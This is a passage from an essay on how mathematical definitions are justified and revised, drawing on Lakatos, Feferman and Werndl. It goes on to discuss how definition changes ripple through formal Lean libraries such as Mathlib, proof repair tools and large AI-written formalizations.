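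Still, uniform convergence is not the only condition that fits the hint. The geometric series 1 + x + x² + … converges for x between −1 and 1, though not uniformly, and its sum 1/(1 − x) is continuous there. Cauchy's argument works for this series because the series converges uniformly on a small interval around each point, and continuity at a point depends only on what happens nearby. An even weaker condition is enough: for every x and every tolerance, some sₙ stays within that tolerance of f throughout some interval around x. One can prove that a pointwise convergent series of continuous functions meets this condition exactly when its sum f is continuous.

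Lean would accept the theorem with any of these conditions. The weakest would be the best choice if the only aim were to assume as little as possible, but it is nearly useless in practice because checking it is about as hard as checking directly that f is continuous. Uniform convergence is stronger than Cauchy's theorem requires, but it is valuable partly because other theorems use it too. For example, if functions converge uniformly on a bounded interval, the areas under their graphs converge to the area under the limit's graph. This can fail without uniform convergence. The functions nxⁿ⁻¹ tend to 0 for 0 ≤ x < 1, yet the area under each graph between 0 and 1 is 1. Feferman notes that the physicist George Stokes found the same notion independently of Seidel.

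Cauchy stated his definitions in words, which left some doubt about what he meant. Someone who formalized his theorem with the uniform reading would get a true statement and a proof that compiles, with no sign that Cauchy might have meant something else. Lakatos later argued for a similar reading. Using the rigorous theory of infinitely small quantities that Abraham Robinson created in the 1960s, he proposed that Cauchy's x ranged over ordinary points and also points infinitely close to them, which makes the theorem correct as stated. Robinson had let x range only over ordinary numbers, and found that Cauchy still needed an extra assumption. Feferman doubts that Cauchy had any coherent theory of the infinitely small, and takes Lakatos's proposal as a warning about rational reconstructions. A proof assistant could verify the theorem under either reading, but which one Cauchy intended is a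 question for historians.

Some definitions are justified almost entirely by their use in a proof. In 1914 Constantin Carathéodory called a set E measurable if, for every set A, the size of A equals the size of the part inside E plus the size of the part outside, where size is a rough measure defined for every set. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (Werndl 2009) quotes a 1950 textbook in which Paul Halmos admits that the concept looks complicated and says its greatest justification is its complete success in proving a theorem about extending measures. Nobody seriously doubts that this theorem is worth having, since much of the modern theory of area and probability relies on it, but a formal proof of the theorem would not include that judgement.

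### Rival definitions turn out to be equivalent

In the 1930s, logicians needed a definition of "mechanical" to prove that certain problems have no mechanical solution. The informal notion was effective calculability. A function on the whole numbers is effectively calculable if a person could work out its values by following fixed rules without ingenuity, given unlimited time and paper.

The primitive recursive functions were too narrow as a definition of calculability. These are the functions built from trivial ones using loops whose length is fixed before they start. A mechanical procedure can list all such functions of a single number as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is then calculable, but it differs from every fₙ at n, so it is not primitive recursive.

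In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed a wider class, which he and Stephen Kleene could describe in two equivalent ways, as the general recursive functions and as the functions definable in Church's lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of functions. Kleene had first tried to refute the proposal with the same diagonal argument. He failed because some rules in the wider class describe calculations that never finish, so fₙ(n) may not exist, and no mechanical method can remove all such rules. In the same year Alan Turing, working independently, analysed what a person can calculate with pencil and paper, given that the person sees only a limited number of symbols at a time and has only a limited number of states of mind. He turned this analysis into a definition of an abstract machine, then sketched a proof that his machines compute exactly Church's functions. Turing's analysis persuaded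 Kurt Gödel, who had not been convinced by Church's proposal.

The equivalences are theorems, and a proof assistant can check them. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these functions are exactly the effectively calculable ones, and "effectively calculable" is an informal notion. One could define it formally in Lean and prove that the definition agrees with Turing's, but one would then have to ask whether that definition is right. Turing wrote that arguments for his definition were bound to be, in the end, "appeals to intuition".

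The agreement between definitions of computability shows that the class of computable functions does not depend on one particular notation. But equivalent definitions can all be too narrow, as those of the primitive recursive functions are. Turing's analysis and Kleene's failed attempt to refute the Church–Turing thesis seem to be better evidence for it, because each bears on whether the class leaves anything out. A function that people could plainly calculate but Turing machines could not would refute the thesis, and nobody has found one in ninety years. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived the thesis from axioms about what an algorithm is. A proof checker could certify such a derivation, but readers would still have to decide whether the axioms are true of algorithms.

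The philosopher Fenner Tanswell, building on Lakatos, has argued that mathematical concepts in general have "open texture", meaning that past usage does not settle how they apply to every new case. This describes "polyhedron" well, since nobody had decided in advance whether a solid shaped like a picture frame counted as one. It describes "calculable" less well, because although mathematicians had not fixed the boundary of that notion either, their independent attempts to do so agreed.

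Proof can also show that a stated justification is wrong. Werndl gives an example from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. A system is Bernoulli if it is equivalent to an endless series of independent rolls of a die. In 1970 Donald Ornstein gave an equivalent definition that does not involve dice. It requires that the possible states can be divided into cells so that (i) the cells the system occupies at different times are independent of each other, and (ii) the complete record of cells, past and future, determines the state. Several philosophers defended this version as a direct description of randomness, arguing that condition (i) expresses independence.

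Werndl answers with a system that satisfies only condition (i). Its states are the points (x, y, z) of a cube. Each step doubles x (subtracting 1 if the result reaches 1), adjusts y so that the step can be undone, and leaves z unchanged. Recording whether x is below ½ at each step gives a perfect sequence of fair coin tosses. But because z never changes, a point in the lower half of the cube stays there, which cannot happen in a Bernoulli system. The independence of the cells therefore does not explain why the definition includes condition (ii). Werndl concludes that the real reason for Ornstein's wording is its equivalence to the definition with dice. Lean could check the cube example and so help rule out a bad reason for a definition, but it would not supply a better one.

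### A wider definition recovers the old cases

Definitions that agree in one setting may disagree in a larger one. A prime is usually a whole number above 1 that has no factors except itself and 1. One could also define it as a whole number above 1 that, whenever it divides a product, divides one of the factors. For whole numbers these definitions are provably equivalent. Now take the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, positive or negative. Here

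6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The number 2 has no proper factors in this system, but it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor. It is therefore prime by one definition but not the other. Algebraists gave the name "prime" to the property about products, and the modern definition of a geometric space relies on that property.

The older spaces were algebraic varieties, which are sets of solutions to polynomial equations, for instance in the complex numbers. Varieties lose some information. The parabola y = x² − t meets the horizontal axis in two points if t is not 0. At t = 0 the points merge, and because x² = 0 has the same solutions as x = 0, you can't tell from the variety that there were two. Varieties also have no natural place for the whole numbers, although number theorists wanted to treat an equation and its remainders modulo every prime as a single geometric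 object.

In the late 1950s Alexander Grothendieck replaced varieties with schemes. Any commutative ring, a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the usual rules, gives a space whose points are the ring's prime ideals. An ideal is a non-empty collection of elements that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. It is prime if it is not the whole ring and if, whenever it contains a product, it contains at least one of the factors. The whole numbers give one point for each prime number, plus one for the ideal that contains only 0. A scheme consists of such spaces glued together, each with its ring of functions. The ring for x² = 0 contains all expressions a + bx, while the ring for x = 0 contains only the constants, so the scheme for x² = 0 still records that two points have merged.

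Every variety has a corresponding scheme, and the maps between two varieties correspond exactly to the maps between their schemes. Lean could check this theorem. But a variety and its scheme are not identical, since the scheme of a line has a point that the classical line lacks, given by the ideal that contains only 0. Mathematicians had to decide that such a correspondence is enough to count as recovering the old notion.

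A new definition can also recover the old cases and still be useless. Suppose we define a "varigraph" as anything that is either a variety or a finite network, with no maps between the two kinds. Every variety is a varigraph, the maps between varieties are unchanged, and a checker would accept a proof of both facts. But there is no benefit to grouping varieties and networks under one name. The theorem about schemes shows only that geometers lost nothing they could state in terms of varieties and their maps. The case for adopting schemes rests on what else they made possible. In 1949 André Weil made conjectures about the number of solutions of equations in finite number systems. These were a fair test of schemes because he stated them before schemes existed. Pierre Deligne completed their proof in 1974 with the methods that Grothendieck and his school had built on schemes.

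Even then the choice of words was open. In 1960 Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné called the general objects "preschemes" and reserved "scheme" for those that are separated, a condition that excludes, for example, a line with one point doubled. Their revised edition of 1971 dropped "prescheme" and called all the general objects "schemes". Every old theorem could be translated exactly into the new terms, so no proof could have settled which convention was better.

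Later geometers have argued for definitions in the same way. The p-adic numbers are number systems in which two numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference, and several people have proposed foundations for geometry over them. The survey *p-adic Geometry* adopts Roland Huber's as "the most natural", and adds that Huber's spaces include schemes and two other established kinds of space. The inclusion is a theorem, but "most natural" is a judgment based on experience of working with these spaces. Scholze's *Étale Cohomology of Diamonds* uses a still wider setting, which recovers Huber's formalism under a finiteness condition.

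A theorem of this kind covers the objects but not the ways of thinking about them. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) describes how algebraic geometry once had several national styles. The Italian school relied on geometric insight and made many errors. It faded with the spread of the abstract style of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name. The subject became more reliable, but Aravind Asok of the University of Southern California regrets that other possible lines of progress closed.

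### The definition proves useful later

Peter Scholze, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has said that the key issue for him is "finding the right definitions" (Thomas, 2018, *The Fields Medal 2018*). He often has a vague idea of what he wants to understand, then finds a definition that lets him express it. In a 2021 interview, reported in Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* (2026), he said he was not that interested in theorems or proofs, and that a good definition must make interesting theorems easy to state and prove.

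Scholze's own main example is an attempt to replace topological spaces, which Felix Hausdorff introduced in 1914 to discuss nearness without distances. A large part of mathematics rests on them, but they combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual notion of nearness, or none, so that every number is isolated. The map from the isolated numbers to the usual ones that sends each number to itself is continuous and pairs the two sets one to one. In ordinary algebra such a map always has an inverse of the same kind, but here the inverse is not continuous. Scholze and Dustin Clausen instead use condensed sets, which are built by gluing together clouds of disconnected points. Decimal expansions form such a cloud, and identifying pairs such as 0.4999… and 0.5 gives the continuous line. With condensed sets, the map no longer reaches everything. What it leaves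 out is a nonzero object that records the difference between the two notions of nearness, and the rules of algebra work again.

A checker can verify that the algebraic rules hold for condensed sets, and that these sets include most of the topological spaces in everyday use. The history suggests that such facts do little to show, at the time, whether a definition matters. The definition was already correct in 2013, but nobody could have proved then that it mattered. That year, Bhatt and Scholze defined what are now called condensed sets only in passing in *The Pro-Étale Topology for Schemes*, while looking for a definition of a different object that would be as simple as the intuition behind it. They gave the sets no name, and Scholze thought of them as a weird aspect of the story. Clausen arrived at the same sets for other reasons and persuaded him around 2018 that they deserved study. Clark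 Barwick and Peter Haine independently found a slightly different version because they wanted to prove a particular result. The 2019 lecture notes then gave a short, clean proof of coherent duality, whose earlier proof was long and technical, and study groups formed in many places.

Part of Scholze's test looks measurable, since one could compare the length of formal proofs before and after a change of definition. Programs that score how interesting concepts are use similar numbers. But a proof's length depends on what the library already contains, and it does not measure the effort of learning the definition. Quanta Magazine describes the new concepts as powerful but hard to learn, and Scholze is unsure how widely mathematicians will use them. Whether something is "interesting" is even harder to measure. The official account of his Fields Medal, Jackson's *The Work of Peter Scholze*, credits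 him with a sense of which new concepts will lead to proofs of important concrete results. That standard is less circular than it may sound, because other mathematicians had usually posed the problems before the concepts existed.

The philosopher Jamie Tappenden has studied how definitions that look artificial turn out to be natural, with the Legendre symbol as a main example. For an odd prime p, the symbol (a/p) is 0 if p divides a, 1 if a is otherwise the remainder of a square on division by p, and −1 if it is not. For p = 7 the squares leave remainders 1, 2 and 4, so the symbol is 1 for these and −1 for 3, 5 and 6. This looks like three definitions stuck together. But the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, and for two different odd primes

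(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, (3/7) is −1, (7/3) is 1 and the exponent is 3, so both sides of the law of quadratic reciprocity are −1. Mathematicians later found that this law is the simplest case of much more general ones. Each of these facts is a theorem that a machine could check, and together they make a strong case that the symbol is not an arbitrary patchwork. Werndl reports his conclusion that judgements about definitions depend mainly on detailed knowledge of the mathematics involved, not on the rules of logic.

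Mathlib's maintainers have to make such judgements constantly, because they normally adopt one official version of each notion. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that the process has been largely democratic, but that it ends in one decision even though there is often no single correct choice. The historian Stephanie Dick sees a further risk that mathematicians will start, without noticing, to prefer concepts that are easy to formalize. A concept could then look fruitful in the library partly because it suited the software.

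### What Lakatos left out

Lakatos wrote mostly about the first of these kinds of reason, that a proof needs the definition. The logician Feferman, who agreed with much of Lakatos's work, complained that he "plays only one tune on a single instrument". If the method of proofs and refutations dates from Seidel in 1847, as Lakatos believed, it can't explain how mathematics grew before then. Mathematicians started using imaginary numbers and points at infinity without needing them to deal with a counterexample. Group theory, linear algebra and general topology grew around concepts that organised large amounts of existing material, rather than around the repair of a faulty proof. Lakatos's conjectures also all have the form "every object of kind A has property B", but many important claims don't, such as the claim that a regular polygon with 17 sides can be constructed with ruler and compass.

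Feferman also thought that ordinary logic could describe Lakatos's examples. Suppose the conjecture is that every A is a B. The proof breaks it into lemmas stating that every A has properties A₁ to Aₙ, and that anything with all of these is a B. When a counterexample appears, the mathematician looks for a missing property Aₙ₊₁ that makes the step to B valid, and adds it to the hypothesis. For Cauchy's theorem, the missing property is uniform convergence.

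Lean could check every line of this, but the description leaves open which property to add. Adding the theorem's conclusion, B, would satisfy all the requirements and make the theorem trivial, which is in effect what Baltzer did with polyhedra. Feferman is right that the logic of the repaired theorem is ordinary. Lakatos adds a reason to prefer some repairs to others, and Feferman himself called proof-generated concepts a first step towards a theory of how mathematicians find good organising concepts.

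Werndl bases her criticism on a detailed study of ten definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, counting different versions separately. She finds that only one, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, came from the needs of a proof. For rolls of a die whose sides have probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 1 for a fair coin and about 1.58 for a fair three-sided die. In the 1950s, the standard test for comparing such systems, the spectral test, could not distinguish one die from another. Equivalent systems must have equal entropy, so their different entropies proved that the coin and the three-sided die are not equivalent. Entropy also measures the average information that a system produces per step. Werndl counts this as a separate justification because it means the definition captures a valuable idea about the natural world.

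Werndl identifies two more kinds of justification. Some definitions are justified because they are equivalent to a condition that mathematicians already care about, as Ornstein's version of a Bernoulli system is. Others are justified because they drop a redundant condition. For example, a σ-algebra, the kind of collection of sets on which one can define a measure, must be closed under complements, countable unions and countable intersections. The condition on intersections follows from the other two, because the intersection of some sets is the complement of the union of their complements. A proof checker can certify this whole argument, but the choice of wording is still a matter of convenience, and Werndl suggests that a beginner may be better off with the longer definition.

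Part of Werndl's case against Lakatos depends on how widely he meant his claims to apply. She points out that he stressed in his doctoral thesis that his account does not apply to all of mathematics, although some passages in the published book read as if it did. Mormann (2002), in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics*, observes that few philosophers had tried to build on the book rather than interpret it, and adds the variation of axioms to Lakatos's proofs and refutations. Werndl's claim that several kinds of justification occur in nearly every mathematical subject is quite plausible, but her evidence for it is limited to one case study, some shorter examples and her general knowledge of mathematics.

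One of Werndl's own examples seems closer to Lakatos than she allows. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf was studying strong mixing, the property that makes a drop of dye spread evenly through a fluid. He conjectured that a system has this property exactly when it is ergodic however long one waits between observations. A system is ergodic if no part of it stays separate forever, except a negligible part or nearly the whole. Hopf could not prove the conjecture, which later turned out to be false, so he asked which weaker property would make the equivalence true and arrived at weak mixing. Werndl classifies this as finding an equivalent of a valued condition. But Hopf also used a new definition to repair a conjecture he could not prove, which is very close to what Seidel did with Cauchy's theorem. Werndl accepts that the two kinds of justification can coincide when the equivalence is part of a conjecture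 that someone wants to establish, though she thinks this is rare.

Readers of finished mathematics usually have to work out the reasons for a definition themselves. Werndl found that the arguments for the ten definitions she studied were mostly implicit, and that several standard textbooks introduce weak mixing or the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy without giving any reason.

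## What happens to checked proofs when a definition is changed?

When someone changes a definition in a formal library, Lean checks everything again, and this rechecking shows which theorems use the definition and which of its conditions they need. On paper, readers get no warning that a definition has changed. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) mentions a book by Hassler Whitney in which a function is "smooth" if its first derivative is continuous. Most authors now require derivatives of every order, so a reader who assumes the modern meaning will misread the theorems.

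### Which proofs depend on a definition

A Lean proof can use an earlier theorem only through its statement, so once the kernel has accepted the theorem's proof, anyone can replace it with a shorter one without breaking anything else. But a later proof can unfold a definition, replacing the name with its contents, and may then fail when the contents change. Library authors therefore prove basic facts about each new notion, called its interface, and try to use only those afterwards. For example, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) points out that outside a few files Mathlib uses only their general properties. Someone could therefore replace the construction.

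The toy library below represents a polyhedron as a few numbers that satisfy three conditions. The conditions come from the counting argument behind the Betti numbers, where `loops` is the number of independent loops of edges and `outlines` is the number of independent outlines of faces.

```
structure Polyhedron where
  (V E F loops outlines : ℤ)
  net    : loops = E - V + 1
  faces  : outlines = F - 1
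  simple : loops = outlines

theorem euler (P : Polyhedron) : P.V - P.E + P.F = 2 := by
  linarith [P.net, P.faces, P.simple]

theorem triangulated (P : Polyhedron) (h : 3 * P.F = 2 * P.E) :
    P.E = 3 * P.V - 6 := by
  linarith [euler P]

def cube : Polyhedron :=
  { V := 8, E := 12, F := 6, loops := 5, outlines := 5,
    net := by norm_num, faces := by norm_num, simple := rfl }
```

In a real library the structure would contain actual vertices, edges and faces, and `net` and `faces` would be theorems with long proofs. The theorem `triangulated` concerns polyhedra whose faces are all triangles. Each face has three edges and each edge belongs to two faces, so 3F = 2E, and it follows that E = 3V − 6. For example, an octahedron has 6 vertices and 12 edges.

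Suppose someone deletes the line `simple` so that the picture frame, with its 17 loops and 15 outlines, counts as a polyhedron. Lean reports two errors. The definition of the cube fills in a field that no longer exists, which is easy to fix. The proof of `euler` also refers to the missing field, but no new proof will work, because the frame makes the statement false. Lean's error mentions only the missing field. `triangulated` produces no error because it uses only the statement of `euler`, which Lean provisionally treats as proved.

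### Three ways to repair the library

One repair is to narrow the structure again by restoring `simple`, which amounts to monster-barring. Both theorems then compile as before, and the error appears instead in the definition of the frame, which would need a proof that 17 = 15. Narrowing a definition generally does not break theorems about all its objects, since they now cover fewer objects. It causes errors where somebody constructs such an object or proves that one exists. A foolish restriction can therefore compile without errors. Lambda's joke requirement of at least 17 edges, for example, would cause no error in a library that contained no small polyhedra.

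Alternatively, the frame can stay and `euler` can take the deleted condition as a hypothesis, as in lemma-incorporation:

```
theorem euler (P : Polyhedron) (h : P.loops = P.outlines) :
    P.V - P.E + P.F = 2 := by
  linarith [P.net, P.faces, h]
```

Now `euler` compiles but `triangulated` fails. Its proof uses `euler P`, which now gives an equation only after somebody proves `h` for P. Lean's only error is that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. The author can add the same hypothesis to `triangulated`, but then every theorem that uses `triangulated` needs it too. This continues up to theorems about particular solids, where the hypothesis can be proved directly. For the cube, Lean can confirm by calculation that 5 = 5.

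The most ambitious repair is to generalize. The structure gets a new number g, the condition `loops = outlines + 2 * g` replaces `simple`, and `euler` now states that V − E + F = 2 − 2g. Its proof is the same apart from the name of one condition. Anyone who constructs a polyhedron must supply g, which is 0 for the cube and 1 for the frame. `triangulated` fails again because its conclusion is false for surfaces with handles. The author has to work out that the correct version is E = 3V − 6 + 6g. With g = 1, this gives the new fact that a ring-shaped surface made of triangles always has three times as many edges as vertices. But it would be quicker to add the hypothesis g = 0 to the old theorem, and Lean would accept that too.

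### Changes that cause no error

After a definition changes, errors show where proofs relied on something that is gone. But Guu stresses that a project may compile without errors after a library update even though its statements no longer express the intended mathematics. A project can avoid the update by keeping an old version of the library, but it then misses any corrections too.

*ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool that tracks which statements a person has reviewed and which reviews an edit makes obsolete. Its example is a function `clamp`, which forces a number x into the range from lo to hi. Someone changes the formula from max(lo, min(hi, x)) to min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two formulas agree when lo is at most hi, but when lo is greater than hi, the function now returns hi instead of lo. Only one of the seven recorded reviews remained valid after this change, and the tool blocked the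 edit. Renaming a lemma left all seven reviews valid.

Test problems for AI provers also change in this way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a problem about perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. The original version wrote out the definition using closures and cluster points. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`, which comes with many ready-made theorems, so the problem keeps its name but gives a prover a different task.

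### Three Lean definitions of a scheme

*Schemes in Lean* (Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes two changes to the Lean definition of a scheme, which was correct but awkward to use. Lakatos didn't discuss this reason for changing a definition. All the versions are mathematically equivalent, so the same objects count as schemes under each.

Buzzard started in late 2017 with two first-year undergraduates, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau. They needed localisation, which adds fractions to a ring. Allowing powers of 2 as denominators extends the whole numbers ℤ to ℤ[1/2], and allowing powers of 3 as well gives ℤ[1/2][1/3]. Mathematicians treat this as the same ring as ℤ[1/6], in which the denominators are powers of 6. But the team had defined localisation as one explicit construction, which built each element of ℤ[1/2][1/3] from a fraction and a power of 3, and each element of ℤ[1/6] from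 a whole number and a power of 6. In Lean these were two different rings. Hughes had proved a key lemma in a form that fitted one kind of ring, and the team needed it for the other. As a result, one line in their source, an online reference work called the Stacks Project, became several hundred lines of Lean.

Lean had accepted the definition anyway. Some computer scientists were sceptical of a definition with no tests, so the team tested it by proving that the space belonging to a single ring is a scheme. That proof worked too. The team did the rewrite because everything had become so messy.

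In the new version, Amelia Livingston and Ramon Fernández Mir replaced "the" localisation with a condition for being "a" localisation, which ℤ[1/2][1/3] and ℤ[1/6] both meet. There are several equivalent ways to state this condition. Neil Strickland proposed one with three parts:

- every allowed denominator has an inverse in the new ring;
- every element of the new ring is a fraction with an allowed denominator;
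- an element of the old ring becomes 0 only if its product with some allowed denominator was already 0.

The standard definition instead describes how the new ring maps to all other rings, which is harder to use in a proof. With Strickland's condition, the team had to prove the key lemma again in greater generality. This was surprisingly easy, because the old proof had used only Strickland's three facts about localisation. The change shortened the code by hundreds of lines. The condition is close to a proof-generated concept, although the team noticed only afterwards that it matched the facts the proof had used.

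The current version removed another duplication. The team had defined sheaves of sets and sheaves of rings separately, and had to prove many results twice. A sheaf is a rule that assigns data, such as a set or ring of functions, to each region of a space, so that pieces which agree can be glued together. Morrison had meanwhile built a category theory library that allowed a single definition, and the version using it entered Mathlib. Any contributor whose change to Mathlib breaks this version has to fix it. The two abandoned versions would almost certainly not compile today.

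### Changing a definition during a proof

The Liquid Tensor Experiment formally checked a theorem of Clausen and Scholze that is central to their treatment of the real numbers as condensed sets. Scholze asked for the check partly because he could not keep all the objects in his head at once. Commelin and Topaz led a team of about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, which finished the check in July 2022.

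The theorem says that certain Ext groups are zero. Roughly, the first Ext group of two objects records the ways to combine them into a larger one, and the higher groups continue the pattern. The team wrote the interface of a notion before its definition. They entered Ext with `sorry` in place of its contents, then stated the properties it ought to have with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Everyone could then use these properties immediately, but could not rely on details of the definition because it had not been written yet.

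Later the team had a working definition of Ext for pairs of objects but needed one for complexes, which are chains of objects linked by maps. A single object counts as a very short complex, so the wider definition includes the old one, as schemes include varieties. The change caused errors in proofs that depended on how the team had built Ext, and Lean listed all of them. According to Commelin and Topaz, proofs that used only the interface should still work unchanged. This seems to me the best argument for using a proof assistant when changing concepts, since the team could widen a central definition midway through a long proof without having to reread everything.

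### Maintaining Mathlib

Changes to Mathlib affect many projects at once. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with 1.9 million lines of code, about 30 maintainers and about 1,500 proposed changes waiting. It calls refactoring and generalization "exceedingly common", but most of the repairs users have to make are simple, such as adopting a new name. When contributors rename a theorem or definition, the old name keeps working for several months and Lean shows a warning with the new one. Mathlib also runs programs that flag fragile proofs, such as those in which a step that needs its input in an exact form follows a step whose output tends to vary.

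Some definitions change only to make Lean faster. Mathlib used to have a single definition of an ordered commutative monoid, a set with an addition-like operation and a compatible order. Yuyang Zhao split it into the operation, the order and their compatibility. The mathematics is the same, but Lean no longer has to search through ordered structures when it needs only the operation. The change cut the time for such searches by 20% and sped up the compilation of all of Mathlib by 6%. Baanen made a similar change to the treatment of structure-preserving maps, which reduced the work of building the library by 19%.

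*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 completed formal projects outside Mathlib that AI agents keep compatible with new versions of Lean and Mathlib. One upgrade broke 44 of the 59 projects then in the archive, and two upgrades later 100 of 143 failed. Another broke only 3 of 148, but the move to Lean 4.34.0 broke 97 of 191. The agents got the archive to compile again each time, though the most recent upgrade needed further work after their initial repairs. The counts don't separate failures caused by changed definitions from those caused by new names or changes in Lean itself, so they don't measure how often a concept has changed.

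### Proof repair

In 1977 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verifying real software was impractical because programs keep changing, and they saw no reason to expect that a changed program would be easier to verify than the original. Researchers working on proof repair try to make re-verification easier. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) begins with a tiny change to a definition in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The definition of a list has two cases, the empty list and an element placed in front of another list, and the change swaps their order. A standard proof about reversing lists then fails because it treats the cases in the old order. Reordering the proof's six lines of tactics, which can be arranged in 720 ways, would not be enough to repair it.

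The tool Pumpkin Pi works on the proof term instead of the tactics. It needs an equivalence between the old and new types, meaning translations in both directions that undo each other. It breaks the equivalence into matching pairs of cases and matching induction principles, replaces the old ones with the new ones throughout the term, and then suggests a readable proof.

Proof repair rewrites old proofs to use a new definition, so that a library can drop the old one. Translating every new object into an old one and applying the old theorem would be simpler, but the library would then have to keep the old definition. Plante, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, illustrate repair with whole numbers. The basic definition builds every number from 0 by adding 1 repeatedly, and a binary version is much more efficient. The repaired proofs mention only binary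 numbers, with a function that adds 1 to a binary number in place of the old step. Plante and colleagues prove that the method covers exactly those changes for which the old and new types can be described by the same set of constructors and the same principle of induction. They also show that repair doesn't need univalence, an axiom that lets one treat equivalent types as equal, which earlier accounts of the method had relied on. Univalence contradicts Lean's rules, so removing it makes a version for Lean possible.

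When a definition expands to cover more objects, the old and new versions are not equivalent. In the toy library, the old polyhedra are equivalent to the new ones with g = 0, so a repair tool could turn every old theorem into a theorem about that special case. But it could not find the term 6g in the general version of `triangulated`. Ringer and colleagues handle the change from lists to lists of a fixed length in much the same way, and leave the proofs about length to the user.

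AI agents are not limited to equivalences, and the kernel checks whatever they write. However, much recent AI research on "proof repair" concerns proofs that were wrong to begin with, like OProver's first attempts. The 127 tasks in *ProofRepairBench* and the 260,000 examples in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* are of this kind. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) is closer to the problem of changed definitions. Parallel agents took six weeks to move CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. The two systems differ too much for a direct translation, so the agents had to reconstruct 4,908 interdependent proof obligations while sharing definitions.

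Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) plan for such changes in *LeanMarathon*. The agent that drafts the structure of a formalization tries to keep the "repair radius" small, meaning the number of declarations that must change if one turns out to be wrong. The system formalized seven theorems on problems posed by Paul Erdős this way, with 258 lemmas and theorems in all. Zhang and colleagues warn that a repair can succeed and still move the code away from the intended theorem, so people settle the final statements and a separate agent compares the code with them.

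If agents can repair thousands of proofs, the work of updating old proofs becomes a weaker reason to keep a poor definition. But the errors are useful only if someone looks at them. An agent that removes the error in `triangulated` by adding g = 0 has followed its instructions, but nobody learns that a more general theorem was possible.

### What is unused code worth?

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see adjusting concepts as one of the main benefits of formalization. Since nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, they think the value of a formal proof is in what people can do with it afterwards, such as generalizing it or improving the concepts. By this standard, code that nobody uses is worth little.

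Their main example is Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team was already formalizing it when the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce its own version in February 2026. The team found that cleaning up Math, Inc.'s code for the 8-dimensional case was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value either. Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof.

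This argument is strongest for theorems that were already certain. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof played a key role for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Messy code may also be useful to machines. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a largely AI-written formalization, suggests that an agent could search a surplus of narrow lemmas for one it needs. But the reviewers also found essentially the same definition under two names, and another definition whose name refers to three unrelated notions. Anyone who wanted to change a duplicated definition would first have to find all the copies.

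Asher and Pellegrino compared the code in four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries that people review. The AI-generated proofs contain between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, against 0.21 to 0.64 in the reviewed libraries. Other proofs cannot cite these claims, so if ten proofs each establish the same fact internally and a definition changes, there are ten places to repair, whereas a separate lemma would need one repair. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37% of declarations as private, compared with 1 to 4% in the reviewed libraries. Other files cannot use private declarations, which makes them easy to change but prevents anyone from building on them elsewhere.

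The libraries' different purposes may explain part of the difference. Mathlib's collection of one-off proofs has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, much like the AI-generated libraries, although only 3.3% of its declarations are private. Asher and Pellegrino left out the Fermat and Stacks code because analysing it would take too many resources. They also have not tested whether their numbers improve when someone reorganizes a library, so it is uncertain how well the numbers track quality.

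### The Stacks Project library

On 4 November 2026 Axiom released a formal version of the whole Stacks Project, the reference that Buzzard's students had worked from. It builds on Mathlib and is roughly seven times as large, with some 16 million lines covering about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the library as a source of definitions and lemmas for other people's proofs, unlike the company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which leads up to one theorem. Coordinated AI agents wrote the library, and each result carries the permanent tag that identifies it in the original text.

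Axiom divides the library into StacksCore, which contains code that a person has compared with the Stacks Project and brought up to Mathlib's standards, and StacksFrontier, which contains AI-written code that has not had this review. Lean checks every proof in both. Volunteers can claim a piece of StacksFrontier, review it and move it into StacksCore, and the aim is to get as much as is reasonable into Mathlib. One of the four maintainers is Kenny Lau, who as a student helped write the first Lean definition of a scheme.

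This answers part of the objection from Avigad and colleagues, because the code is organized for reuse and the unreviewed part is clearly labelled. But people still have to read just as much code. *MathlibPR* describes human review as the bottleneck on Mathlib's growth, and 16 million lines will take people far longer to review than they took the agents to write. Improving a definition in StacksCore may also break proofs throughout StacksFrontier. Agents can probably fix most of them, but a reviewer will still have to decide which failures need a patch and which show that the new definition is worse than the old one.

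## How are wrong formal statements found and corrected?

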